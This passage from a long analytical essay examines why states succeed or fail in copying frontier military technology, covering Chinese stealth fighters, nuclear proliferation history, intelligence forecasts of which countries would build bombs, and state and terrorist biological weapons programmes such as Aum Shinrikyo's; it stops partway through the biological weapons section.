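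The Gillis' central claim, that China could not quickly copy its way to the frontier, has held up well. The J-35 also took about twelve years to develop, from its forerunner's first flight in 2012 to its own debut. In *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), the Gillis wrote that China would need a long and expensive process of trial and error and that "shortcuts will go only so far". Their argument implies slow improvement through repeated failure, and they never said that China was bound to fail.

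Their article's pessimism about engines has held up less well. It quoted defence specialists who thought China was unlikely to narrow the gap soon, but China no longer depends on Russia for the J-20's engines. Earlier Chinese engines wore out too quickly between overhauls and burned too much fuel, and there are no public figures on either for the new ones. The J-20 and the F-22 have never fought each other, so the claim that the J-20 is inferior is still a judgement based on photographs, leaks and expert opinion.

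In December 2024 people photographed two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft in flight. No other country had a comparable fighter in service, so China could not have taken one apart or stolen the finished plans for one. The quality of the new aircraft is unknown, but if either becomes a good aircraft, China will have moved from copying to designing at the frontier, and a theory about the difficulty of imitation will no longer help much in predicting how far China can advance.

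## Nuclear weapons programmes

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a copy of an American atomic bomb, four years after the Americans tested the original. China took much longer to develop a counterpart to the F-22, but the first atomic bombs were easier to copy because they had far fewer parts than a stealth fighter. The bigger obstacle was making fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), which required a new industry.

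### What Soviet spies supplied

The Soviet Union already had strong physicists. Shortly before Germany invaded in June 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton estimated, in unpublished work, how much material a bomb would need. Holloway, a Stanford historian who met several of the Soviet bomb-makers, points out in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that physicists in a number of countries were following the same lines of research.

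That autumn a spy in London sent Moscow a British report which concluded that a bomb was possible. Nobody acted on it for about a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. In September 1942 Stalin ordered a small project, and Igor Kurchatov, who became its scientific head, read the report soon afterwards. He judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was more feasible than he had thought. Beria had access to the same report but didn't know enough to assess it. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa later complained to Stalin that Beria was directing work he didn't understand.

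The most valuable Soviet spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, who sent a detailed description of the bomb. Theodore Hall, a nineteen-year-old physicist there, sent less, but his material helped to confirm what Fuchs had supplied. According to *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history by the US Department of Energy, the first Soviet bomb was virtually identical in design to the one the Americans tested in July 1945. Soviet engineers also had the Smyth Report, a technical history of the American bomb programme that the US government published in August 1945.

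Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues about the spies, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings. The physicists then redid the work themselves, and many of them credited him with remarkable scientific intuition.

As Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?*, this makes it hard to say how much time espionage saved. OSTI puts the saving at 12 to 18 months or more. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article on Holloway's history of the project, gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without intelligence, two or three years later than it did. Both figures are informed guesses, but both imply that the spies brought the bomb forward and that the Soviet Union would have built one anyway.

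The Soviet hydrogen bomb project allows a rough comparison between physicists with stolen information and physicists without it. After Fuchs passed on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb in 1948, the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study the weapon. Zeldovich's group received the stolen material and Igor Tamm's did not. Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, came up with the idea for the device the Soviet Union tested in 1953. The stolen material described American thinking in 1946, six years before the Americans tested a hydrogen bomb, so it may not have been worth much. But the episode suggests that Soviet physicists could do original work at the frontier, and people with that ability get the most out of stolen documents.

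### Why uranium and factories set the pace

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get uranium. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secured 97 per cent of the world's known supply. Uranium had few uses before the war, so nobody had looked hard for it, and it later turned out to be fairly plentiful.

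A Soviet team searching Germany found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That is close to the lower estimate of the time saved by all Soviet espionage, although a year saved on the reactor is not quite the same as a year saved on the bomb. In 1946 the Soviet Union found much larger uranium deposits in its occupation zone in Germany.

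The Soviet project had perhaps a thousand people in early 1945. Stalin made it the state's highest priority two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, and by 1951, according to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on it. About half of them prospected for uranium or mined it, and another third worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and production plants. Kurchatov had originally aimed for a bomb in 1947. Problems at the first plutonium production reactor closed it for a year, and the enrichment plant, which was meant to supply bomb-grade uranium, produced none until 1951.

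A simple model shows why a stolen design could not solve this problem. Let $D$ be the years needed to design a bomb and $M$ the years needed to make the material. If the two proceed side by side, the first bomb takes

$$T = \max(D, M)$$

If $D$ is three years and $M$ is four, a spy who delivers a finished design on the first day saves no time. Espionage did save the Soviet Union some time, probably because it also shortened $M$. The spies sent some information about production, and Fuchs reported a problem with plutonium that Soviet physicists had not known about because they had no samples to study. Knowing which methods had worked also spared Kurchatov some dead ends. But as Wellerstein notes, most of the effort in building a bomb goes into producing the material, and the Soviets had to work out most of that process for themselves.

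Gordin argues that the shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet industry slowed the Soviet bomb project more than physics did. Stalin could force an impoverished country to put the bomb before food and housing, and prisoners did much of the manual labour. In *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of a Russian account of the project, Holloway (2004) adds that haste damaged the environment and led managers to neglect workers' health. Few other states could have raised their capacity so quickly, or would have been willing to use these methods.

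### The Nth Country Experiment

The Soviet designers were among the best physicists in the world and had a stolen design, so their success is weak evidence about whether an ordinary country could design a bomb. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to find out. "Nth" stood for whichever country might be next.

According to the National Security Archive, Livermore gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but no classified information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because an experienced designer might have revealed with a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track.

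Dobson and Selden finished their design in about three years, after roughly three person-years of work. The laboratory staged a hypothetical test in April 1967, and the two then briefed government agencies on the design. They didn't learn whether it would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

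Three young physicists did in three person-years what many people had regarded as the great secret of the bomb. Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore was selective, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists at Los Alamos had not known, and they could draw on twenty years of published physics.

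Nobody built the device, so the experiment tested only $D$. The project's report assumed that the imaginary country had the laboratories, factories and trained staff it needed, and estimated that producing the material would be the main expense. A country with good physicists but none of these resources would have produced only a design on paper.

### Pakistan, Libya and Iraq

Later programmes differed more in their capacity than in what they could get from abroad. The table gives start dates and durations from Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), a study of why nuclear projects succeed or fail.

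| Programme | Help from abroad | Resources at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, from 1945 | Stolen design, German specialists and ore | Excellent physicists, a vast forced mobilisation | Tested a bomb after 4 years |
| Pakistan, from 1972 | Stolen designs, foreign assistance | Engineers and reactor experience, little money | Succeeded after 18 years |
| Iraq, from 1982 | Foreign technical assistance | Money and scientists, weak institutions | Ended after 9 years, with the Gulf War |
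| Libya, from 1970 | Equipment and documents | Money, very few trained people | Gave up after 33 years |

Pakistan's best-known source of foreign technology was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Dutch uranium-enrichment industry in the early 1970s and took designs home. China is also widely reported to have helped. Pakistan was one of the poorest countries ever to build a bomb, but it had run a research reactor for years before it decided to try, and it had engineers who could work from the designs. Even so, they needed more than a decade. Hymans dates Pakistan's success to 1990, but many accounts say it could have assembled a weapon in the 1980s.

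Khan later ran a network that sold nuclear technology to other countries, including Libya. David Albright, an expert on the network, concluded that Pakistan's government had not approved the sales to Libya, according to Carnegie Endowment (2010). Although Libya bought from the man who had helped Pakistan succeed, it never came close to building a bomb. The two cases are about the nearest this history comes to a controlled comparison.

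The main difference was staffing. Libya had no research reactor when it began its programme in 1970, though it acquired one later. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, reconstructed the Libyan and Iraqi programmes from archives and interviews. She found that almost every Libyan initiative stalled soon after it began, mostly because the programme could not find enough staff, according to VCDNP (2017), a research centre in Vienna. The lack of capacity also kept Libya from seeing how far it was from a bomb. At one point officials believed they were five years away, but people who knew more about the work would have been less optimistic.

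The comparison is slightly unfair to Libya, because it bought most of Khan's technology only in the last several years before it gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and Pakistan had needed longer than that. But by then Libya had been trying for more than 25 years and had built very little that the purchases could add to.

Iraq had both money and scientists, and it came much closer to a nuclear weapon than Libya did. Braut-Hegghammer thinks it could have succeeded during the 1990s if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. The war that followed and the inspections after it ended the programme. She argues that Saddam and Muammar Gaddafi had both weakened their states' institutions, leaving them unable to carry out a project this large. Libya's institutions were much weaker than Iraq's.

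She also argues that neither leader made the bomb his top priority. A review of her book *Unclear Physics* in the New York Review of Books describes both men as ambivalent about nuclear weapons and more concerned with preserving their regimes. This complicates the case for capacity as the bottleneck, because a government that wanted a bomb more might have hired more people and interfered with them less. Asmussen notes in *Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer* that both programmes were well funded and had international assistance, some of it from the UN's own nuclear agency, so money at least was not the problem.

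### Can a country forget how to build a bomb?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that written knowledge is never enough, because designers also rely on tacit knowledge. If all designers stopped work and trained no successors, much of this tacit knowledge would die with them. In their view, nuclear weapons would then be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense, and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent a good deal.

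MacKenzie and Spinardi draw part of their evidence from Los Alamos. Many physicists had expected designing a bomb to be easy once the fissile material was available. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's account in The Independent, Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because the task would be too simple. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

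The Nth Country Experiment is weaker evidence against this view than it appears. Its physicists had no contact with designers, but they stopped where much of the engineering at Los Alamos began. Frank, who had spent years designing weapons, thought that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts but that real understanding would be much harder to pass on.

The Soviet case counts partly against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Fuchs sent documents but never worked on the Soviet project, so its staff had almost no chance to learn alongside someone who had already built a bomb. They still built one in four years. They had to redo the work, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect, but good physicists and engineers with enough resources could acquire the missing skills. The lack of tacit knowledge seems to have made the Soviet bomb slower and more expensive to build, but not impossible.

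The gap in tacit knowledge may have mattered more in Libya, which had few people who could have relearned anything. Such a gap delays a country that has experienced engineers, but it may be permanent in a country that lacks them. The argument also applies to disarmament. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make it harder for a state to return to nuclear weapons after giving them up.

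### Hymans on bad management

Hymans shows that later nuclear weapons programmes were slower than earlier ones, even though they had more published physics and better tools to draw on. He counts 17 states that made a dedicated attempt. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three had succeeded by the time he wrote, in about 17 years on average. Six had failed, and Iran's was unresolved.

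Hymans blames politics when nuclear weapons programmes struggle. He argues that scientists do this kind of work well when leaders respect their professional standards and don't interfere. In states with weak institutions, nothing stops a leader from setting impossible deadlines, promoting favourites or punishing people for honest reports. Hymans told The Diplomat (2012) that Iraqi scientists had no protection from Saddam Hussein's moods because Saddam was, in effect, the state.

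The averages are weaker evidence than they look. The three later successes took 5 years in South Africa, 18 in Pakistan and 29 in North Korea, so one very slow project accounts for much of the increase. Among the six failures, war ended Iraq's project after nine years, an Israeli air strike apparently ended Syria's after six, and South Korea gave up under American pressure after eight. None of these three lasted close to the later average of 17 years. Hymans could reasonably reply that Iraq should have finished before the war at the earlier pace. Even so, only a few projects clearly had enough time and failed anyway.

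The countries that tried to build a bomb after 1970 also tended to be poorer and less well organised than those that tried earlier, because most of the leading industrial countries had by then either built one or decided against it. They faced tighter export controls and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Hymans considers the treaty, alliances, military threats and economic resources, and concludes that none explains the pattern well enough. With seventeen cases, it is hard to rule out that several of these factors together explain it.

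China is better evidence for his theory because the comparison is within one country. Mao Zedong badly wanted a bomb, but Nie Rongzhen, who managed the project, had the freedom to run it well, according to a review of Hymans's book by Carnegie Endowment (2013). China tested its first bomb in 1964. Two years later Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which put politics ahead of science, and Hymans says that the programme deteriorated quickly and did not recover until about a decade after Mao's death. The scientists still had access to everything they knew in 1964. China's 1967 hydrogen bomb test does not fit this timing neatly, but work already under way could explain it.

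The Soviet Union is the difficult case. Beria ran the bomb project, and its scientists worked among informers and expected severe punishment if the first test failed. A story later circulated that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in advance and, when the bomb worked, replaced each one with a medal. Holloway doubts the list existed, but he thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position.

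Yet Beria usually left technical decisions to people who understood them. When party officials went after Lev Altshuler, a physicist at the weapons laboratory who had defended genetics against Stalin's favoured biologist, Khariton told Beria that the project needed him, and Beria let him stay. Khariton was criticised in a personnel report for paying too much attention to qualifications and too little to politics. People feared the leader in both Stalin's Soviet Union and Saddam's Iraq, so fear alone cannot explain why one project succeeded and the other did not. Hymans's theory fits the Soviet case only if the deciding factor is whether scientists could make their own technical judgements, however frightened they were. This reading is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test from outside.

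### Kemp on fixed technology and rising skill

Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) takes almost the opposite view from MacKenzie and Spinardi. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, studied gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, in twenty countries. He argues that nearly any state could now develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help, and that existing policies would not have stopped the countries that did so in the past.

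Kemp argues that the technology needed for a first bomb has stayed the same while countries have become steadily more capable. Unlike a manufacturer trying to match the best fighter aircraft, which keep improving, a state that wants a simple nuclear weapon needs only to reach a level that others reached decades ago. More states pass that level as their industries improve, so export controls stop fewer of them. Kemp concludes that governments should put more effort into addressing the reasons why states want nuclear weapons, although, as Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports, he does not want to abolish the controls.

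Libya failed to develop centrifuges even with equipment from abroad, but it was an exceptionally weak state and is only a small exception to Kemp's claim, which covers "nearly all" states. A more general problem is that countries that tried to develop centrifuges may have been more capable than those that never tried, so their record could make the task look easier than it would be for the rest.

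Kemp and Hymans disagree less about engineering than one might expect, since Hymans accepts that building a bomb may have become technically easier. He denies that most governments could organise the work. Capacity includes both having enough good engineers in a country and being able to get several thousand people to work carefully together for ten years, and a government can have the first without the second. Pakistan slowly managed both. Iraq had many of the engineers, but historians still disagree about whether its organisation would have been good enough.

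Kemp fears that governments will rely on export controls that no longer work, while Hymans fears that they will exaggerate what a hostile state can do and start an unnecessary war, as he thinks the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Forecasts of how many states would build the bomb have been exaggerated in much the same way.

### Help from other states

In *Importing the Bomb*, the American political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that foreign help has made a considerable difference to which states get nuclear weapons. It should make little difference if Kemp is right that most states can do without it. Kroenig collected data on what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance, meaning state-sponsored transfers that are critical to making weapons, such as designs, weapons-grade material or the facilities to produce it. States that received this assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons,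 and so were states with more capacity of their own.

Israel is the clearest example in Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) of how sensitive nuclear assistance helps spread nuclear weapons. France gave Israel such assistance from 1959 to 1965, and Israel had probably built its first weapon by 1967. Kroenig considers lesser forms of help, such as assistance with an ordinary power reactor, much less dangerous.

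Comparing states that received help with states that did not will overstate the effect of the help, because suppliers choose whom to help and some of what recipients achieved came from their own capacity. Kroenig himself argues that suppliers choose for strategic reasons, often to constrain a shared enemy, and a country gains little by arming a partner that cannot use what it receives. Israel, for example, had excellent scientists and a strong reason to want a bomb, and would probably have got one eventually without France.

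A government that builds a plant for an ally usually also sends engineers, who can train local staff. The Soviet Union helped China in this way until 1960, when it withdrew its advisers. China tested a bomb four years later, so the Chinese had evidently kept much of what they had learned. Libya got far less training with its purchases from Khan's network. Albright thinks Pakistan's government had not approved those purchases, but Kroenig counts them as sensitive assistance from Pakistan, so Libya is one of the recipients in his data that never built a bomb. Kroenig's finding may therefore owe as much to the transfer of capacity as to the transfer of equipment.

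Kroenig's data describe the past, and Kemp's claim is mostly about the present, so both could be right if foreign help used to be decisive and has become less so. Even then, controls might be worth having. Wellerstein says that well-informed officials such as Groves wanted secrecy to make the bomb slower and more expensive for other countries to get, and never expected it to stop them forever. Groves's control of uranium delayed the Soviet Union by a year or two, which was not long enough to change Stalin's mind. Libya's difficulties lasted 33 years, and by the end its government no longer wanted the bomb.

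## Forecasts of which countries would build nuclear weapons

In 1957, American intelligence agencies began regularly estimating which countries might build nuclear weapons next. Their forecasts, and those of outside experts, are a good test of how well access and capacity alone predict who will develop a technology. The forecasters recorded which countries could build a bomb and how long each would need, and these estimates can now be compared with about sixty years of results.

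### The forecasts of 1957 to 1963

The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Production in Fourth Countries* (1957) estimated which countries could make a nuclear weapon from their own resources. Canada could make one within a year of deciding to, France could in 1958, and Sweden could in 1961. West Germany would need about five years if it could get high-grade uranium, and Belgium would need up to ten. China, Israel, Australia and Poland would need significant foreign help.

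Some outside experts relied more heavily on measures of industry. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a history of these forecasts, describes a 1960 study by the National Planning Association, an American research group. The group used indices of technology and industry and concluded that 12 countries could each make two to four plutonium weapons within five years. It named another 14 that lacked either the skilled staff or the money.

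The National Intelligence Estimate *Nuclear Weapons and Delivery Capabilities of Free World Countries* (1961) graded 14 non-communist countries on four indicators: domestic uranium, nuclear research, nuclear power and industrial resources. For seven of them, it also estimated how soon each could build a first device if foreign help stayed at roughly its then-current level.

In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told President Kennedy that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reprints McNamara's table, which includes a column on each country's motivation. A month later, Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975, "unless we are successful"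 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He was arguing for a nuclear test ban, so this was more a warning than a forecast. Yusuf says Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 new nuclear states, but the figures in the transcript are totals that include the existing four.

The agencies were calmer in the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, completed in June 1963. They named eight countries with the resources to build and deliver nuclear weapons within ten years, but thought that only China had started and that Israel would probably try.

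| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1957 | Canada, France, Sweden, Belgium and probably West Germany could build a weapon within ten years without foreign help | By 1967 France had done so, and so had China and Israel, which had foreign help |
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 countries could build weapons within five years | Two had by 1965: France and China |
| McNamara, February 1963 | Eight more nuclear powers possible by 1973 | Two of the eight: China and Israel |
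| Kennedy, March 1963 | 10 nuclear powers possible by 1970, 15 or 20 by 1975 | Six in 1970, and seven in 1975 if India's 1974 test counts |
| Intelligence agencies, June 1963 | Eight more countries could build weapons by 1973, but only China and probably Israel would try | China and Israel |

Yusuf attributes the early pessimism partly to forecasters paying too much attention to technology and too little to intent. That is a fair criticism of the National Planning Association but a less fair one of the intelligence agencies, which wrote in June 1963 that political determination would probably matter more than wealth or technical skill.

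### Capability and motivation compared

The next table combines the agencies' June 1963 estimates of the time each country would need with the motivation column from McNamara's table.

| Country | Time to a first device | Motivation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years after decision | Very low | Never built one |
| Israel | 2–3 years | Moderate to high | Had a weapon by 1967 |
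| Sweden | 2–3 years | Unclear | Secret research, but no weapon |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | Moderate | Never built one |
| India | 4–5 years | Low, but depends on China | Tested a device in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 years | Low | Never built one |
| Japan | 5–6 years | Very low, but depends on China | Never built one |
| China | Possibly as early as 1964 | High | Tested in October 1964 |

Speed was a poor guide to who would build a bomb, since Canada could have built one faster than almost any other country but did not. Motivation was a better guide, though Egypt had a moderate to high motivation and McNamara's table put it more than ten years from a weapon. A forecaster who required both the ability to build a bomb within six years and at least a moderate to high motivation would have picked only China and Israel. With so few countries, the rule's success could be luck, and a slightly lower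 threshold would have added West Germany.

The 1961 grades show the weakness of capability scores more clearly. The analysts did not add them up, but if "major" counts as 3, "moderate" as 2, "small" as 1 and anything less as 0, France gets the maximum of 12, Canada 11, Sweden 9 and West Germany 8. Israel gets 3, level with Switzerland and the Netherlands and ahead of only Egypt. Yet the same analysts expected Israel to have a device by 1966–67, which was about right. They knew two facts that the grades did not cover, that Israel had hostile neighbours and that France was helping it build a reactor.

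Judgements about motivation could also be wrong. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the agencies thought in October 1964 that Israel had not yet decided to build a bomb. The Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) records that by December the CIA thought Israel had probably decided not to. The agencies also thought in October that India would probably decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years, but it took almost ten years. Forecasters therefore have to keep checking a country's motivation, which can change much faster than its industry.

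### Why most of the capable countries never built a bomb

In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was able to. Canada had not made any, although by the CIA's estimate it had been able to for three years.

Some of the apparent capability depended on other countries' permission. Italy was building three large power reactors in 1963, but two needed enriched fuel, which suppliers sold only with inspections to prevent military use. The third could run on natural uranium, but Italy would have had to import it. Sweden had good reactors but no plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel.

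The forecasts could also mislead by treating one crude bomb as a useful nuclear force. The agencies estimated that a minimal programme, making one or two bombs a year, would cost $140–180 million up to the first test. A programme making 15 to 30 a year would cost $600–700 million. France had spent about $2.5 billion on its whole nuclear programme by the end of 1962. Israel's likely targets were a few hundred miles away, but Canada and most European countries would have needed long-range bombers or missiles to threaten the Soviet Union. Several countries that could afford a bomb may reasonably have decided that a bomb alone was not worth having.

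None of this explains why Canada, which had uranium, reactors and skilled staff, did not build a bomb. All its political parties opposed a national bomb, and Japan's public was also strongly opposed to one. Analysts recorded this reluctance years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it, though it may have helped it last.

Alliances gave some countries less reason to build nuclear weapons. The 1963 analysts thought West German interest in a bomb would rise if Germans came to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a collection of studies on proliferation, report that security guarantees reduce the incentive to build. But Sweden, which was neutral and had no formal guarantee, didn't build nuclear weapons either, even though its armed forces wanted them and ran secret research on them. Public opposition,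 cost and hopes for disarmament seem to have contributed.

In 1975 the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and incentive to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. Only Pakistan and South Africa went on to build weapons. The best evidence that outside pressure worked comes from countries that started weapons work and then stopped. South Korea and Taiwan both stopped under American pressure, so lack of interest cannot fully explain why they didn't build weapons.

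Pressure of this kind also makes the forecasts hard to evaluate. After China's test, President Johnson appointed a Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which concluded that a major American effort could stop or slow the spread. Lavoy thinks the policies that followed slowed it considerably. If so, Kennedy's warning may have helped prevent what he feared. The size of the effect is hard to estimate, because the countries that signed the treaty most readily were often those with the least interest in a bomb.

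### Countries that looked too weak

Forecasters also underestimated some countries. In August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, a CIA report still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable date.

The agencies got the date of China's first test right, but for the wrong reason. In June 1963 they thought China would most likely test in late 1964 or later, using plutonium from a small reactor they believed they had seen in photographs. China tested in October 1964, but with highly enriched uranium, which the CIA had not expected China to have before 1966.

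In 1966 the agencies thought South Africa would need substantial outside help to get nuclear weapons. Lavoy considers this an underestimate of what the country could do alone, since it had built six by 1989. North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006, was not on the CIA's 1975 list.

These governments wanted a bomb enough to build the capacity they lacked or get help from abroad. A capability score counts the capacity a country has before it decides to build a bomb, but a country can gain much of that capacity afterwards. The National Planning Association's 1960 lists named 26 countries in total but left out Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, three of the seven countries that have acquired nuclear weapons since the start of that year. Leaving out Pakistan and North Korea was reasonable for a study that looked only a few years ahead, but using the same lists for the rest of the century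 would have been a serious mistake.

### How researchers score capability

Political scientists later tried to measure capability more systematically. In *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984), Stephen Meyer asked whether countries build nuclear weapons simply because they can. To assess whether a country had the materials, industry and skills for a simple weapons programme, he used indicators including uranium deposits, steel, electricity, nitric acid (used to separate plutonium) and several kinds of engineers. He found that capability alone did not explain countries' decisions, which also depended on political and military motives.

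Jo and Gartzke (2007) reduced Meyer's list to seven items and gave each country one point for each item it had. They analysed separately which countries had weapons programmes and which had weapons. Countries with higher scores were more likely to have a programme, as were countries with more serious security threats. Technical capability did less to explain which programmes produced a weapon, while economic strength and domestic politics did more. One likely reason technical capability explained less is that countries with very low scores seldom start programmes, so the countries that do start them have fairly similar scores.

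Adding up points also hides bottlenecks. A country that lacks only uranium scores six out of seven, the same as a country that lacks only nitric acid. The second can probably buy nitric acid from a chemical company, but the first may be stuck for years. The items are also ordinary enough that many countries eventually acquire most of them, after which those countries' scores hardly differ. And the index doesn't measure whether a government can run a large project, which Hymans thinks usually decides the outcome.

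Nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon without having done so, is a more direct measure. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, define it as having a working plant to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. They count 32 states that have had such a plant at some time, 10 of which have obtained nuclear weapons, so a forecast based on latency alone would have been wrong about the other 22.

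Even this measure partly reflects intent, because some governments build such plants to make bombs. Others may want the plant mainly for the influence it brings. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* cites a Yugoslav general who warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. For a government with this strategy, being able to build a bomb may substitute for building one.

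Researchers disagree about whether ordinary nuclear power, which the 1961 analysts counted towards capability, makes proliferation more likely. Victor Gilinsky, an American nuclear regulator, called it the "quickest, cheapest, and least risky route" to a weapon. Miller (2022), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a power programme adds technical skill but also draws foreign attention and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. Gartzke and Kroenig, however, cite Brown and Kaplow (2014), which found that technical help from the International Atomic Energy Agency made proliferation more likely. Both could be right if reactors built under close foreign scrutiny carry less risk than training and equipment supplied with little scrutiny.

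### Setting an upper limit

A capability estimate can set an upper limit on how many countries could build a weapon within a given period. Let $t_i$ be the shortest time country $i$ would need, counting any help it could get. The number of countries that could have a weapon within $T$ years is then at most

$$N(T) = \text{the number of countries with } t_i \le T$$

According to the June 1963 figures, four countries (Canada, Israel, Sweden and China) could build a nuclear weapon within three years, and eight could within six. Of these eight, only China had a weapon after three years, and only China and Israel had one after six, so the number of countries that built weapons stayed below the number judged able to.

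The CIA's 1957 list fails as an upper limit on which countries could build nuclear weapons because it counted only what countries could do alone. Three countries built their first weapons in the following decade, and the CIA had judged that two of them, China and Israel, would need foreign help. A useful limit has to allow for help from abroad and for skills that a country could develop in the meantime. Allowing for both is manageable in a five-year forecast. In a thirty-year forecast, the limit excludes hardly any country if Kemp is right that nearly any state could now develop a basic centrifuge.

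The limit doesn't give the probability that a country below it will build a bomb. Knowing whether the country is trying to build one is more helpful for estimating that. Hymans counts 17 states that made a dedicated attempt, and ten of them (59 per cent) succeeded, compared with 31 per cent of the states that have had an enrichment or separation plant. But an attempt is easier to hide than a large plant, and in 1964 the CIA misjudged Israel's intentions even though it knew about the reactor.

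## Biological weapons programmes

Biological weapons, which use living microorganisms or the toxins they produce, require nothing as hard to obtain as fissile material. Most of the equipment and much of the science are also used in medicine and ordinary research, so governments cannot restrict them as tightly. Officials have often concluded that such weapons must be easy to make.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, thinks they reached this conclusion by treating biological weapons like nuclear ones. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that the real barrier is knowledge, because living organisms behave unpredictably and skill in civilian biology does not transfer easily to weapons work. By her count, only the United States and the Soviet Union have succeeded in developing biological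 weapons, and their success was limited.

### Aum Shinrikyo

In the 1990s, the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme discovered so far, according to Bleek in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*. The cult had money, science graduates and access to published research. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, asks why it failed despite its impressive resources and dedicated staff.

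The cult did make a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin. Its attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about 20 people and made thousands ill. Its chemical and biological programmes had the same leaders, money and motive, so comparing them is more informative than comparing Aum with a government. The comparison is imperfect because the cult may have had better chemists than biologists.

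Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of the cult for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) drew on interviews and correspondence with former members of the cult's leadership. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's explanation that a trained chemist could rely largely on written procedure, whereas the biological work needed a hands-on feel that the cult's staff lacked. Its chief biologist was a virologist, but much of the work involved bacteria, so counting the cult's graduates would have overstated its expertise.

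The cult's organisation also hindered its weapons work. Senior members ran the projects themselves and often exaggerated their progress to please the leader, Shoko Asahara. The Japanese police were remarkably lax, but even their occasional attention led the cult to shelve its weapons programmes several times. The cult also lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

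Aum kept returning to biological weapons after each failure. Asahara eventually wondered whether Americans were calling these weapons easy to make as a trick to waste terrorists' time. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the enemy's repeated warnings about how easy they were to make had drawn his group's attention to them. Exaggerating how easy a weapon is to make can therefore encourage people to try.

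### How the Soviet and Iraqi programmes lost know-how

In her article *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that gathering the right information and experts does not guarantee success. For her later book of the same title, she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and searched archives. She attributes each programme's results partly to its organisation, management and working relationships, and partly to outside conditions such as foreign help and political support.

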